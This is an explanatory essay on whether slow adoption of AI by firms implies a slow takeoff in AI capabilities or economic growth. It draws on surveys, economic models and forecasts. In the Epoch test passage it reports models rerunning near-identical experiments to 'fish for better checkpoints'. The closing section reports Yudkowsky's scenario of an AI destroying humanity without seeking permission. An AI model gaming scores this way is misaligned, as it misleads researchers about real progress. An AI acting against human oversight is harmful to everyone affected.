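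Old software is the main obstacle in some places. In 2020, for example, state computers limited how Congress could raise unemployment benefits. Businesses are already using AI to avoid such constraints. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which 32 per cent of respondents' organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with AI.

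### Reasons to expect the old pace

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training as radiologists, because AI would be better at the job within five years. Ten years later, forecasters expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan notes that the reason does not seem to be that anyone has found an ability at which radiologists outperform AI. Radiologists do more than read scans, and somebody has to be accountable for a missed tumour. If an AI system misses one, the hospital, the software company and the doctor who relied on the software may all be sued, and a hospital's lawyers will want to know who would be liable before they let the system work alone.

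Liability and privacy also seem to limit AI use by less senior staff. Researchers have tried to predict which occupations will use AI by comparing what it can do with the tasks in each job. One such prediction was that 61 per cent of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use it, but only 16.8 per cent do, according to the St. Louis Fed. Use was also lower than predicted for prescribing treatments and for checking documents for accuracy, where mistakes can have serious consequences. But 49 per cent of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI, about twice the predicted share. The survey's economists suggest that people find unexpected uses for AI when they have some freedom over how they work.

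Unwritten knowledge is another obstacle. Tawil describes an OpenAI test that used tasks from 44 occupations. Each task would take a professional about seven hours. On 220 of them, experts judged the work of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, to be at least as good as a person's 83 per cent of the time. But an employee also has to know things that nobody puts in the instructions, such as which client hates surprises and which figures in the sales database are wrong. Narayanan argues that AI will have to learn much of this by doing the work, as self-driving cars did over decades of driving. AI might learn faster if firms let it read their emails and attend their meetings, though that requires a good deal of trust.

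Many workers do not trust AI yet. In a Gallup poll reported in Semafor's *Why your employees aren't using AI*, nearly half of those who did not use AI had ethical objections or worried about privacy and security. Some feared that AI would replace them. A worker with that fear has little reason to explain to an AI system how the job is really done.

Even firms willing to adopt AI have to redesign their work, and the best evidence of how disruptive this is comes from factories. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau data on American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. Factories that adopted AI became less productive at first. Half-finished goods piled up, and the factories bought robots and cut staff. Early adopters that got through this period later grew faster than other firms.

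McElheran and colleagues conclude that these losses were largely real, not just the measurement error behind the productivity J-curve. An earlier version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* found the losses were concentrated in older businesses. About a third of the losses at older factories came from abandoning structured management practices, such as tracking production targets. Managers may have expected the AI to make these practices unnecessary.

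The factories used AI to run machines and forecast demand before ChatGPT existed, so the findings may not apply to a law firm using a chatbot. They do show that firms can still struggle to reorganise when the technology is modern and the power is already connected. We don't know whether today's AI would have helped those managers avoid their mistakes.

### Effects on jobs so far

The most worrying evidence is about people starting their careers. Tawil reports a Stanford study which found that, since ChatGPT's release, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Older workers were unaffected. The reverse happened with telephone operators, when existing workers suffered and young women found other jobs. Employers can replace beginners by not hiring them, and beginners have less of the unwritten knowledge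 that AI lacks.

Other economists dispute how much of this decline AI caused. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. These companies employ many young people in exposed jobs. The Stanford researchers allowed for shocks that hit a whole firm, but a firm that needs to save money may have reasons unrelated to AI to stop hiring junior programmers first.

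In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI in 2023 and 2024, and linked their answers to official data on pay and hours. Chatbots saved users about 3 per cent of their time on average, but had no detectable effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations. The estimates are precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent. They are good evidence about the chatbots of 2024, but much weaker evidence about agents that can do a day's work unsupervised.

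American businesses also report little change. According to Tabarrok, 2.3 per cent of those using AI told the Census Bureau in the winter of 2025–26 that it had increased their employment over the previous six months, and 2.0 per cent said it had reduced it. The other 95.7 per cent reported no change, a slightly larger share than two years earlier. Nine in ten executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. Over the next three, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent.

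Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). American employers usually lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people a month, so the layoffs attributed to AI are roughly 0.3 per cent of the total. The count could be too high if managers blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or too low if they prefer not to mention it. It also leaves out people whom companies decided not to hire because of AI. Goldman estimates that building data centres has raised construction employment 319,000 above trend, but few laid-off copywriters can retrain as electricians quickly.

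HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026) that unemployment was only 4.0 per cent in November 2026, although employers cut 6,000 jobs overall. Mass displacement would have raised unemployment well above that, but a modest loss of entry-level jobs might not have, particularly if young people responded by staying in education.

These findings can all be true if AI has so far changed who gets hired in a few occupations without changing total employment much. Bonney and colleagues found that, among otherwise similar firms, those that had built AI into more of their business functions were more likely to have reduced employment, while those whose workers only used it for individual tasks were not. This correlation does not prove that AI caused the cuts, but it suggests that the effects so far may be small partly because most firms using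 AI have not built it into much of their business, and that they could grow as more firms do.

### Is AI not yet worth using, or are people slow to use it?

Workers may use AI for only 6 per cent of their hours because it isn't useful for the rest, or because they and their employers haven't learned how to use it. A much better model could raise use quickly if the limit is usefulness, but if people are slow to learn, it would mostly widen the gap between what AI can do and what they do with it.

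Most businesses that don't use AI give the first explanation, with about 62 per cent saying that it isn't applicable to them (Poets & Quants, 2026). They may be right, but a firm that has never tried AI is not a reliable judge of what it could do. Firms do seem to adopt AI roughly when they intend to. At the start of 2025, about 9 per cent of firms planned to be using it within six months, and about that share were using it by the end of June, according to a Federal Reserve (2026) note. Most of the others had not planned to adopt it.

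There is also good evidence that adaptation to AI is slow. Field studies had already found large benefits from much weaker models. For example, *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which call-centre workers became 14 per cent more productive. But it also cites a McKinsey survey in which more than 80 per cent of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on their earnings. The St. Louis Fed article finds that people who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do, even among people doing similar work. They seem to learn with experience, although keen users may simply have started earlier.

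A comparison between countries supports the same conclusion. Europeans can use nearly all the same AI tools as Americans, yet in early 2026 the share of workers using them ranged from 25.6 per cent in Italy to 36.3 per cent in Britain, against 43.0 per cent in the United States, according to the St. Louis Fed. The share of work hours spent using AI was more than three times as high in the United States as in Germany. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) attributes an important part of the gaps to differences in workers and types of firm, since AI is worth more to a bank than to a farm. But it also finds that use is closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage them to use AI. If AI simply weren't good enough yet, encouraging people to use it would make little difference.

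Better data could separate the two explanations more cleanly.

| Comparison | If AI is not yet worth using | If users are slow |
|---|---|---|
| The same firm before and after a much better model appears | Use jumps within weeks | Use keeps rising at its old pace |
| People using an unchanged model for a year | Use stays flat | Use grows as they learn |
| New and old firms doing the same work | Both use it about equally | New firms use it much more |
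| Tasks on which AI is demonstrably reliable | Most people already use it | Many people still do not |

These comparisons would require following the same firms for years and recording which models they used, for which tasks, and how much they produced. AI companies have records of how their customers used the models, but usually not of what those customers produced. The Census Bureau can link its survey to other business records, but it surveys each business for only a year, much less time than large firms took to reorganise around computers.

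The ideal evidence would come from an accident that gave some places AI before others, as the location of hydroelectric plants did with electricity. AI has had few such accidents, because it became available almost everywhere at once. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT in 2023, but only for about a month. Researchers may learn more from firms that ban AI because of a cautious lawyer or an insurer's rules and later lift the ban. If those firms catch up with their competitors within a few months, most of the delay was in getting permission. If they need as many years as their competitors did, they had to do the same slow work of reorganising, even though they started with better AI.

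## The argument that slow diffusion makes takeoff slow

One argument for a slow takeoff is that firms may need as many years to reorganise around AI as they needed for computers. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" is the best-known case for this view. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they reject fast-takeoff scenarios. Their case mainly concerns what Davidson calls impact takeoff, the growth of AI's effects on the world. It supports a slow capabilities takeoff only with an extra assumption about how laboratories make progress.

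### From slow organisations to slow takeoff

The argument has three premises:

1. AI changes the world only when people use it.
2. Use spreads only as fast as organisations can change.
3. AI can't get much better at real work without feedback from use.

Narayanan and Kapoor defend the claim about use by distinguishing AI methods, such as language models, from the products companies build with them. A better model doesn't help a patient until somebody turns it into a medical product, a hospital buys that product and the staff change how they work. They think AI's risks, like its benefits, come mainly from deployment, so they consider the speed of laboratory progress largely irrelevant.

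Some of their evidence about organisations comes from a list of about 50 systems that inform high-stakes decisions by predicting what people will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. They found that most of these systems used statistical techniques that were decades old. Organisations have good reason to be cautious, because errors in a complicated model are hard to find. For example, the hospital software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so cases that doctors had already caught inflated its test results. In real hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases.

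Narayanan and Kapoor explain why progress needs feedback by comparing self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess in hours by playing against itself. The cars also improved by practising, but they took more than two decades because developers can't let a car crash a million times while it learns. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI in many industries to improve more like the cars. Some firms may even have to go through this learning process separately, because so much of a firm's knowledge is unwritten.

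However, this is a claim about products. Narayanan and Kapoor write that their argument holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. They doubt that methods will improve that fast, but for other reasons, such as researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas. Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework is correct unless there is some discontinuity, for example through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI develops better AI without human help. Slow diffusion would also slow capabilities only if researchers inside AI laboratories depended on feedback from ordinary users.

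### Cowen's bottlenecks

The economist Tyler Cowen is optimistic about AI but expects its effects to be modest. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth. After 30 years, that would make the economy about 16 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been.

One of Cowen's reasons is the *cost disease*. When some industries become more productive, their products get cheaper, and people spend a growing share of their income on industries that have not improved. Much of the economy therefore already consists of universities, government offices and other organisations that are slow to adopt anything new.

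Another reason is that speeding up one step makes the slow steps around it matter more. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, patients still have to wait for the Food and Drug Administration to approve the drugs.

Cowen also uses the *O-ring model*, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the extreme case, the worst performer sets the standard for the whole team. Suppose a job has ten steps that must all go right. AI does nine of them with 99 per cent reliability, and a person does the last with 90 per cent. The job succeeds about 82 per cent of the time. A perfect AI would raise that only to 90 per cent, because most of the failures come from the person's step.

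Cowen's appeals to history are weaker. American growth has rarely strayed far from 2 per cent a year, but that record comes from technologies that each replaced only a fraction of human work, and Cowen admits he has no satisfactory explanation for it. He also cites the forty years electricity took to spread, but factories spent much of that time waiting for cheap power.

### Why one very fast task changes little

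The economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti include bottlenecks in a model of the whole economy in "Past Automation and Future A.I.: How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion". A *weak link* is a task that nobody can yet speed up and that limits the output of everything that depends on it. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports that in their model, AI and other automation raise output by only 4 per cent by 2040, and an explosion in growth might be detectable some time after 2100.

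Suppose an insurance claim takes ten hours of work, two for writing and eight for inspecting the damage and negotiating. If AI makes the writing instant, a claim takes eight hours and the same staff can handle 25 per cent more of them. No further improvement in AI writing will help. In general, if AI makes a share $s$ of the work $m$ times as fast, output is multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1 - s + s/m}$$

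| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Output if AI is 10 times as fast | Output if AI is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 times | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Jones and Tonetti's model is more flexible, since firms can partly make up for a shortage of one kind of work with more of another, but it leads to a similar conclusion. While people still do most of the work, the speed of the AI hardly matters compared with how much of the work it can take over.

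The insurer in this example adopted AI immediately. Weak links can therefore keep economic growth modest even if diffusion is fast, so this argument is separate from Narayanan and Kapoor's. Weak links limit growth much less as AI takes over the remaining tasks, as the last two rows of the table show.

The main dispute is how soon that happens. Jones and Tonetti fit their model to more than forty years of data, and *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* questions whether the relationships in those data will still hold after recent AI progress. In the model, new ideas improve every task, but real inventors have a strong incentive to work on whichever task is the bottleneck. The model also treats ideas about AI like any other ideas, so it cannot represent AI that mainly speeds up AI research.

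### Laboratories adopt AI first

In the *AI research feedback loop*, AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. According to the British AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), agents at AI companies already write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects, agents propose and test their own ideas, though people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

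The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research doesn't involve hospitals or insurers. An AI laboratory can use a new model months before selling it. Adoption is also easier there because most of the laboratory's work is done in software, it records its experiments, and its staff understand AI better than anyone else.

The loop would also barely show up in surveys of AI use. If 50,000 people worked on frontier AI in the United States, they would make up about 0.03 per cent of American workers. They could hand all their work to AI without noticeably changing the national figures, so those figures are weak evidence of how fast capabilities will improve.

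Narayanan replies that automating research tasks is different from making research progress faster. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release products only moderately faster and still need engineers. Narayanan expects people to keep the work that is hard to specify, such as deciding what to try next, and thinks this work will remain a bottleneck even if AI can do every well-defined task. Individual scientists have also become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could worsen this slowdown if everyone uses similar models and has similar ideas.

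This is a serious objection to a rapid loop, but it describes a bottleneck among the laboratory's own staff, which is unrelated to slow diffusion.

Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on how hard new ideas are to find. Jones and Tonetti's equation for ideas can be applied to AI methods alone:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{\phi}$$

Here $A$ is the quality of AI methods, $R$ is research effort and $c$ is a constant. If $\lambda$ is below 1, doubling the research effort less than doubles the rate of discovery, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent $\phi$ measures how far earlier discoveries make new ones easier. Now suppose AI does all the research, so that effort grows in proportion to $A$. Substituting $A$ for $R$ and dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate:

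$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{\lambda + \phi - 1}$$

If $\lambda + \phi$ is 1.2, every doubling of $A$ raises the growth rate by 15 per cent, and progress keeps accelerating. If the sum is 0.8, every doubling lowers the growth rate by 13 per cent. Nobody knows whether the true sum is above or below 1. The equation also assumes that the laboratory has enough chips for all the experiments its AI researchers want to run.

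### Where forecasting models put the delay

In Davidson's "compute-centric" model, AI's abilities depend on how much computing power goes into training and how efficiently the software uses it. As AI automates more research, chips and software improve faster, which leads to more automation. Davidson gives about even odds that AI will go from being able to readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to all of them in under three years. "Readily" here means that organisations would need up to a year to change how they work. In the model, investors also spend more once they notice what AI can do, so society's reaction to AI speeds up takeoff.

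The GATE model, released in 2025 by the research group Epoch AI, combines AI development with a model of the economy in which investors choose how much to spend on chips, research and other capital. *Adjustment costs* make fast investment more expensive, so doubling the stock of chips in one year costs more than doubling it over five. These costs can slow AI itself, because AI needs the chips. But they represent only the difficulty of building quickly. Firms in the model do not spend years learning to use AI once AI can do a task.

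The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, models progress inside the leading laboratories. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain how they estimate when AI will be able to replace a company's programmers. Their favourite method starts with how much AI currently speeds programmers up. If programmers work $u$ times as fast with AI, the method measures how quickly $u - 1$ doubles and extends the trend. Another method uses AI companies' revenue, so customer adoption can affect the forecast, but only as a sign of how capable AI has become.

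| Model | What sets the pace | Delay outside the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti | Tasks that still depend on people | Weak links, even if adoption is fast |
| Davidson | Computing power, software and automated research | Up to a year to change workflows |
| GATE | Investment in chips, research and other capital | Extra cost of investing quickly |
| AI Futures Project | Automation of coding and research | None, except indirectly through revenue |

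None of these models refutes Narayanan and Kapoor's account of organisations, because none includes decades of slow reorganisation. The omission should have fairly little effect on their forecasts of capabilities, since most of the work that advances capabilities happens in laboratories. There is more reason to doubt their forecasts of economic growth.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

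In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of how well its models predict text. The record covers their state after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. The measure is the average

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. Lower is better, and researchers call $L$ the *loss* or *log-perplexity*.

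OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This means the probability that a model typically gave to the right answer rose by about 2 per cent a year before the change and about 17 per cent a year after it.

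AI may not have caused this acceleration. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then caught up by applying two years of ordinary human research at once. This fits the flat stretch in the data that Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, where the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Mowshowitz also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, and adds that OpenAI acknowledges its test sample is small.

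The loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that it omits *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which models learn by trying tasks and getting feedback. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. The loss can also break its trend when measured capabilities do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that on 5 December, METR researchers offered a possible explanation for why this had happened with OpenAI's loss and two capability indices.

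Better evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because METR's staff could examine internal data and interview researchers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on a capability index at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

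Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They put the overall rate at 1.9 and attribute 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7, to AI. METR would not have been surprised by an overall rate of 1.3 or 3, and the same 80 per cent share would then put AI's effect at 1.2 or 2.6. At 1.2, AI is a useful research tool, and at 2.6, the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research is well under way.

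Even the figure of 1.7 surprised the forecasters. Three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given a chance of less than 4 per cent to at least that much acceleration by November 2026. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. By that term they mean roughly the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in their earlier scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75 per cent.

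The new forecast relies heavily on METR's report, but outsiders cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. The public evidence has another plausible explanation. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page begun in 2024), notes that progress at OpenAI also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason step by step. Nobody credited coding agents for that speedup, because they were still poor. Anthropic may have had the same one-off improvement a year later. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but thinks AI accounts for most of it now.

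### What AI still fails to do

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested a harder part of research, coming up with a new method. Owen and Bye chose a recent paper on a training technique in which an AI learns from its own mistakes. They gave 3,000 hours of chip time to each of two models that had never seen the paper, and asked them to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing one.

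OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading. After Owen and Bye adjusted for slower training, the figure was 15 per cent, and Sol seemed to have copied existing methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 found nothing that worked. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score; Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that appeared to remember the human paper did better, but still did not match its result.

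Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) found something similar in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally posed the questions rejected both results. Narayanan thinks AI could soon overcome such weaknesses in creativity and judgement, so he does not base his case against an intelligence explosion on them.

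These failures are compatible with METR's estimate. Under the weak-links formula, AI could make research 1.7 times as fast by doing 41 per cent of the work instantly and none of the rest. The real share is probably different, since research also depends on computing power. But if people still did the other 59 per cent, research could never exceed 1.7 times its old pace, however good AI became at its share. For the loop to keep accelerating, AI has to take over more of the work it failed at in Epoch's test.

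AI is probably speeding up research at the leading laboratories, though outsiders cannot measure the speedup well. In the autumn of 2026 it could not yet run that research alone. One test of one technique is weak evidence about 2027, particularly since Owen and Bye think models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

### What laboratories need from everyone else

A laboratory still depends on the rest of society for chips, electricity, money, data and permission, and delays in getting any of these could slow its progress.

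Chips and electricity come from factories and power stations that take years to build. Leaving aside AI's help with research, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to slow AI progress. If a laboratory's researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments to finish, even infinitely fast AI researchers would only double its pace, unless they also chose better experiments. This limit depends on how fast people can build, and would be the same even if every office in the country already used AI.

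Funding for AI development depends more directly on diffusion, since customers pay for much of the computing. So far, a small amount of use has brought in a lot of revenue. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Americans were using AI for only about 6 per cent of their working hours. A few heavy users, many of them programmers, can finance a laboratory while most firms have barely begun to use AI. Investors can also pay for computing before the customers arrive, though they may lose patience.

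If Narayanan and Kapoor's feedback premise applied to research, it would matter most for data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of 12, while better methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. However, much of the improvement in data came from collecting more text and filtering it better, which a laboratory can do without waiting for hospitals to adopt AI. AI could advance quickly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and slowly in work such as running a hospital, where only experience shows what went wrong.

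Slow regulators can hold back AI in hospitals, but a laboratory doesn't need their permission to try a new training method. Slowing the loop requires deliberate action. Kaplan describes a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories should agree on limits and not pass each one until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Such an agreement could slow capabilities takeoff considerably, but not because ordinary firms are slow to change.

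### Economic effects and capabilities

A moderate version of the argument holds for economic effects. Firms need years to reorganise, and weak links limit the gains even at firms that reorganise quickly. The delay should be longest where work is physical, mistakes are dangerous or somebody has to accept legal responsibility, and it could be short in software. Forty years is a poor default estimate of the delay for the whole economy, because AI users do not have to wait for power lines, and AI can do some of the reorganising.

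The argument gets weaker as AI becomes more capable. If people still do half of the work, their pace limits total output, but if they do only 1 per cent of it, output can be a hundred times as high. An AI that could do nearly all office work could also redesign offices, or run new firms that had no old habits to change. Narayanan is probably right that no laboratory milestone will put everyone out of work overnight. But to conclude that the change will take decades, one must assume that there will always be plenty of essential work that AI cannot do.

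Slow diffusion is a weak reason to expect a slow takeoff in capabilities. Progress might still be slow because good ideas get harder to find, because chips are scarce, or because governments and companies decide to slow down, but none of these causes depends on how quickly organizations adopt AI. The exception is funding, because if AI spread so slowly that revenue fell far short of what investors expected, laboratories would have to buy fewer chips and progress would slow.

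## The argument that weaker AI will transform the economy first

Paul Christiano also expects a slow takeoff, but he defines the term differently. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the start of the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, so even a slow takeoff would bring the fastest growth on record.

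### Why a slightly worse AI should come first

Christiano argues that before an extremely capable AI there would be a slightly worse one that was almost as useful, so the economy would already be growing very fast when the stronger AI arrived. He expects AI that could raise growth to 50 per cent a year to arrive some years before AI that could raise it to 100 per cent.

Competition for profit is one reason to expect weaker AI to transform the economy first. If investors will pay for an AI powerful enough to take over the world, then it would probably have been worth spending half as much six months earlier on one that could transform the world but not take it over, and collecting enormous profits in the meantime.

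History mostly supports this argument too. AI Impacts looked for cases where world output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found only two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC. But estimates of output that long ago are largely guesswork, and the earlier case coincides with the start of farming, one of the few past changes as large as the one Christiano expects from AI.

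The argument also depends on quick adoption. Christiano accepts that current AI is slow to deploy, but he expects deployment to take less time as AI becomes more powerful.

### How fast firms would have to adopt AI

Suppose that AI multiplies the output of any firm that adopts it by $M$. If firms that make up a share $s$ of the economy have adopted it, AI has multiplied total output by $1 + (M-1)s$. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent, $s$ rises at the rate $ks(1-s)$, so AI adds

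$$g = \frac{k(M-1)\,s(1-s)}{1 + (M-1)s}$$

to the growth rate. This is small at first, when few firms are adopting AI, and small again at the end, when few are left to adopt it. Setting the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero gives

$$1 - 2s - (M-1)s^2 = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{1}{\sqrt{M}+1}$$

and putting that value back into the first equation gives the peak:

$$g_{\max} = k\,\frac{\sqrt{M}-1}{\sqrt{M}+1}$$

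The fraction is always less than 1, so AI can never add more than $k$ to growth, however productive it makes its users.

A four-year doubling requires continuous growth of $\ln 2/4$, or about 17 per cent a year. Ordinary growth supplies nearly 3 percentage points of that. The table shows AI's peak contribution if it spreads as electric motors did in factories ($k$ = 0.15), and if it spreads as fast as American businesses have recently adopted it ($k$ = 0.5). The last column shows the longest time AI could take to spread from 10 to 90 per cent of the economy and still produce a four-year doubling, with ordinary growth included.

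| $M$ | Peak at $k$ = 0.15 | Peak at $k$ = 0.5 | Longest spread that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6% | 8.6% | 3.6 years |
| 10 | 7.8% | 26% | 15 years |
| 100 | 12% | 41% | 25 years |

Electric motors took about 29 years to cover that range. If AI spread at the same pace, it would have to make firms more than 4,000 times as productive to double world output in four years.

At the faster rate, a tenfold gain would be enough. But that rate includes every business that uses AI at all. The share of American working hours in which people use AI has risen more slowly, with a $k$ of about 0.26, and at that rate a tenfold gain would be just short of enough. Both rates come from the first years of the curve, so neither is a forecast.

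### AI that improves while it spreads

The formula's main limitation is that it holds $M$ fixed, whereas AI keeps getting better while firms adopt it. If $M$ grows at rate $m$, growth gains a second term:

$$m \times \frac{sM}{1 + (M-1)s}$$

The fraction is the share of total output that comes from firms using AI. If these firms produce a quarter of output and $M$ doubles every year ($m$ = 0.69), improvement adds 17 percentage points to growth even if no other firm adopts AI. This is the best reply to the table, but it assumes that firms get the full benefit of each new model as soon as it appears. They can switch models in an afternoon, but redesigning their work around each one would take much longer.

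Rapid improvement also brings the one-year doubling closer. The blog post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into an AI-driven part and everything else. If the AI-driven part starts small and grows much faster than the rest, it hardly affects total output until shortly before it dominates.

In his reply to the post, Christiano gives an example in which AI can do anything people can, so total output is AI's output plus people's, and AI's output triples every year. The first one-year doubling starts when AI produces as much as people do, because over the next year the total grows from two to four times people's output. Over the previous four years, AI's output rose from about 1 per cent of people's to 100 per cent, which nearly doubled the total, and ordinary growth makes up the difference. Takeoff therefore only just counts as slow by his test. Two years before the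 one-year doubling began, AI produced only a ninth as much as people.

If AI's output quadruples every year instead, the one-year doubling starts when AI produces half as much as people. By then, total output has grown by only about half over the previous four years, plus ordinary growth, so takeoff is fast.

Christiano once put the chance of a fast takeoff by his test at 30 per cent. In the reply he raised it to between 40 and 50 per cent, mostly for cases close to the boundary. He thinks takeoff will be slower than in his example because AI and people will need each other's work, and because computers take time to build. But he also thinks the small number of people doing AI research is a reason to expect a faster takeoff. AI equivalent to a few million workers could greatly speed up that research while adding almost nothing to the output of a world with billions of workers.

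He thinks the biggest question is how much revenue AI earns before it becomes transformative. Tens of trillions of dollars a year would make a slow takeoff very likely, while tens or hundreds of billions would leave the speed of takeoff uncertain. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of $68 billion a year. If its revenue kept growing by 47 per cent a quarter, which would be extraordinary, it would pass $10 trillion a year around the end of 2029. The AI Futures Project expects AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, when Anthropic would, at that rate, be earning a few hundred billion dollars a year. If that forecast is right and a one-year doubling follows soon afterwards, there probably won't be time for a four-year doubling first.

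### Industries that AI may not be allowed to change

In *Heretical thoughts on AI*, the economist Eli Dourado asks what would happen if AI changed everything except the economy. He examines four large industries and finds that better software would not remove the main obstacle in any of them. In housing the obstacle is local land-use policy, and in energy it is permits, lawsuits and public opposition. Rules such as the ban on supersonic flight over land hold back American transport. In medicine, a clinical trial that once cost $10,000 per patient can now cost $500,000, mostly because of how the industry works.

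Dourado expects AI to transform the media, where few rules restrict it. But the media make up perhaps 2 per cent of world output, so even doubling their output would add only about 2 per cent to the total.

Dourado concludes that productivity will stagnate until politics changes, and he does not discuss takeoff. But if regulation kept AI's economic effect small until AI could persuade or overpower the regulators, as in Davidson's extreme scenario, Dourado's evidence for slow growth would also be evidence against a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense.

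This reading is weakest in assuming that every large economy would keep AI out. Dourado's examples are mostly American, and a country that let AI build houses and power stations could grow so much faster than its rivals that they would be under great pressure to follow.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who thinks it will probably kill everyone, makes a similar point about regulation. In a written debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), he said he expected economic growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until AI suddenly destroyed humanity. He argued that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would do little good, because most of the delay is in getting permission to sell it. Regulation would not delay an AI that killed everyone, because the AI would not seek permission.

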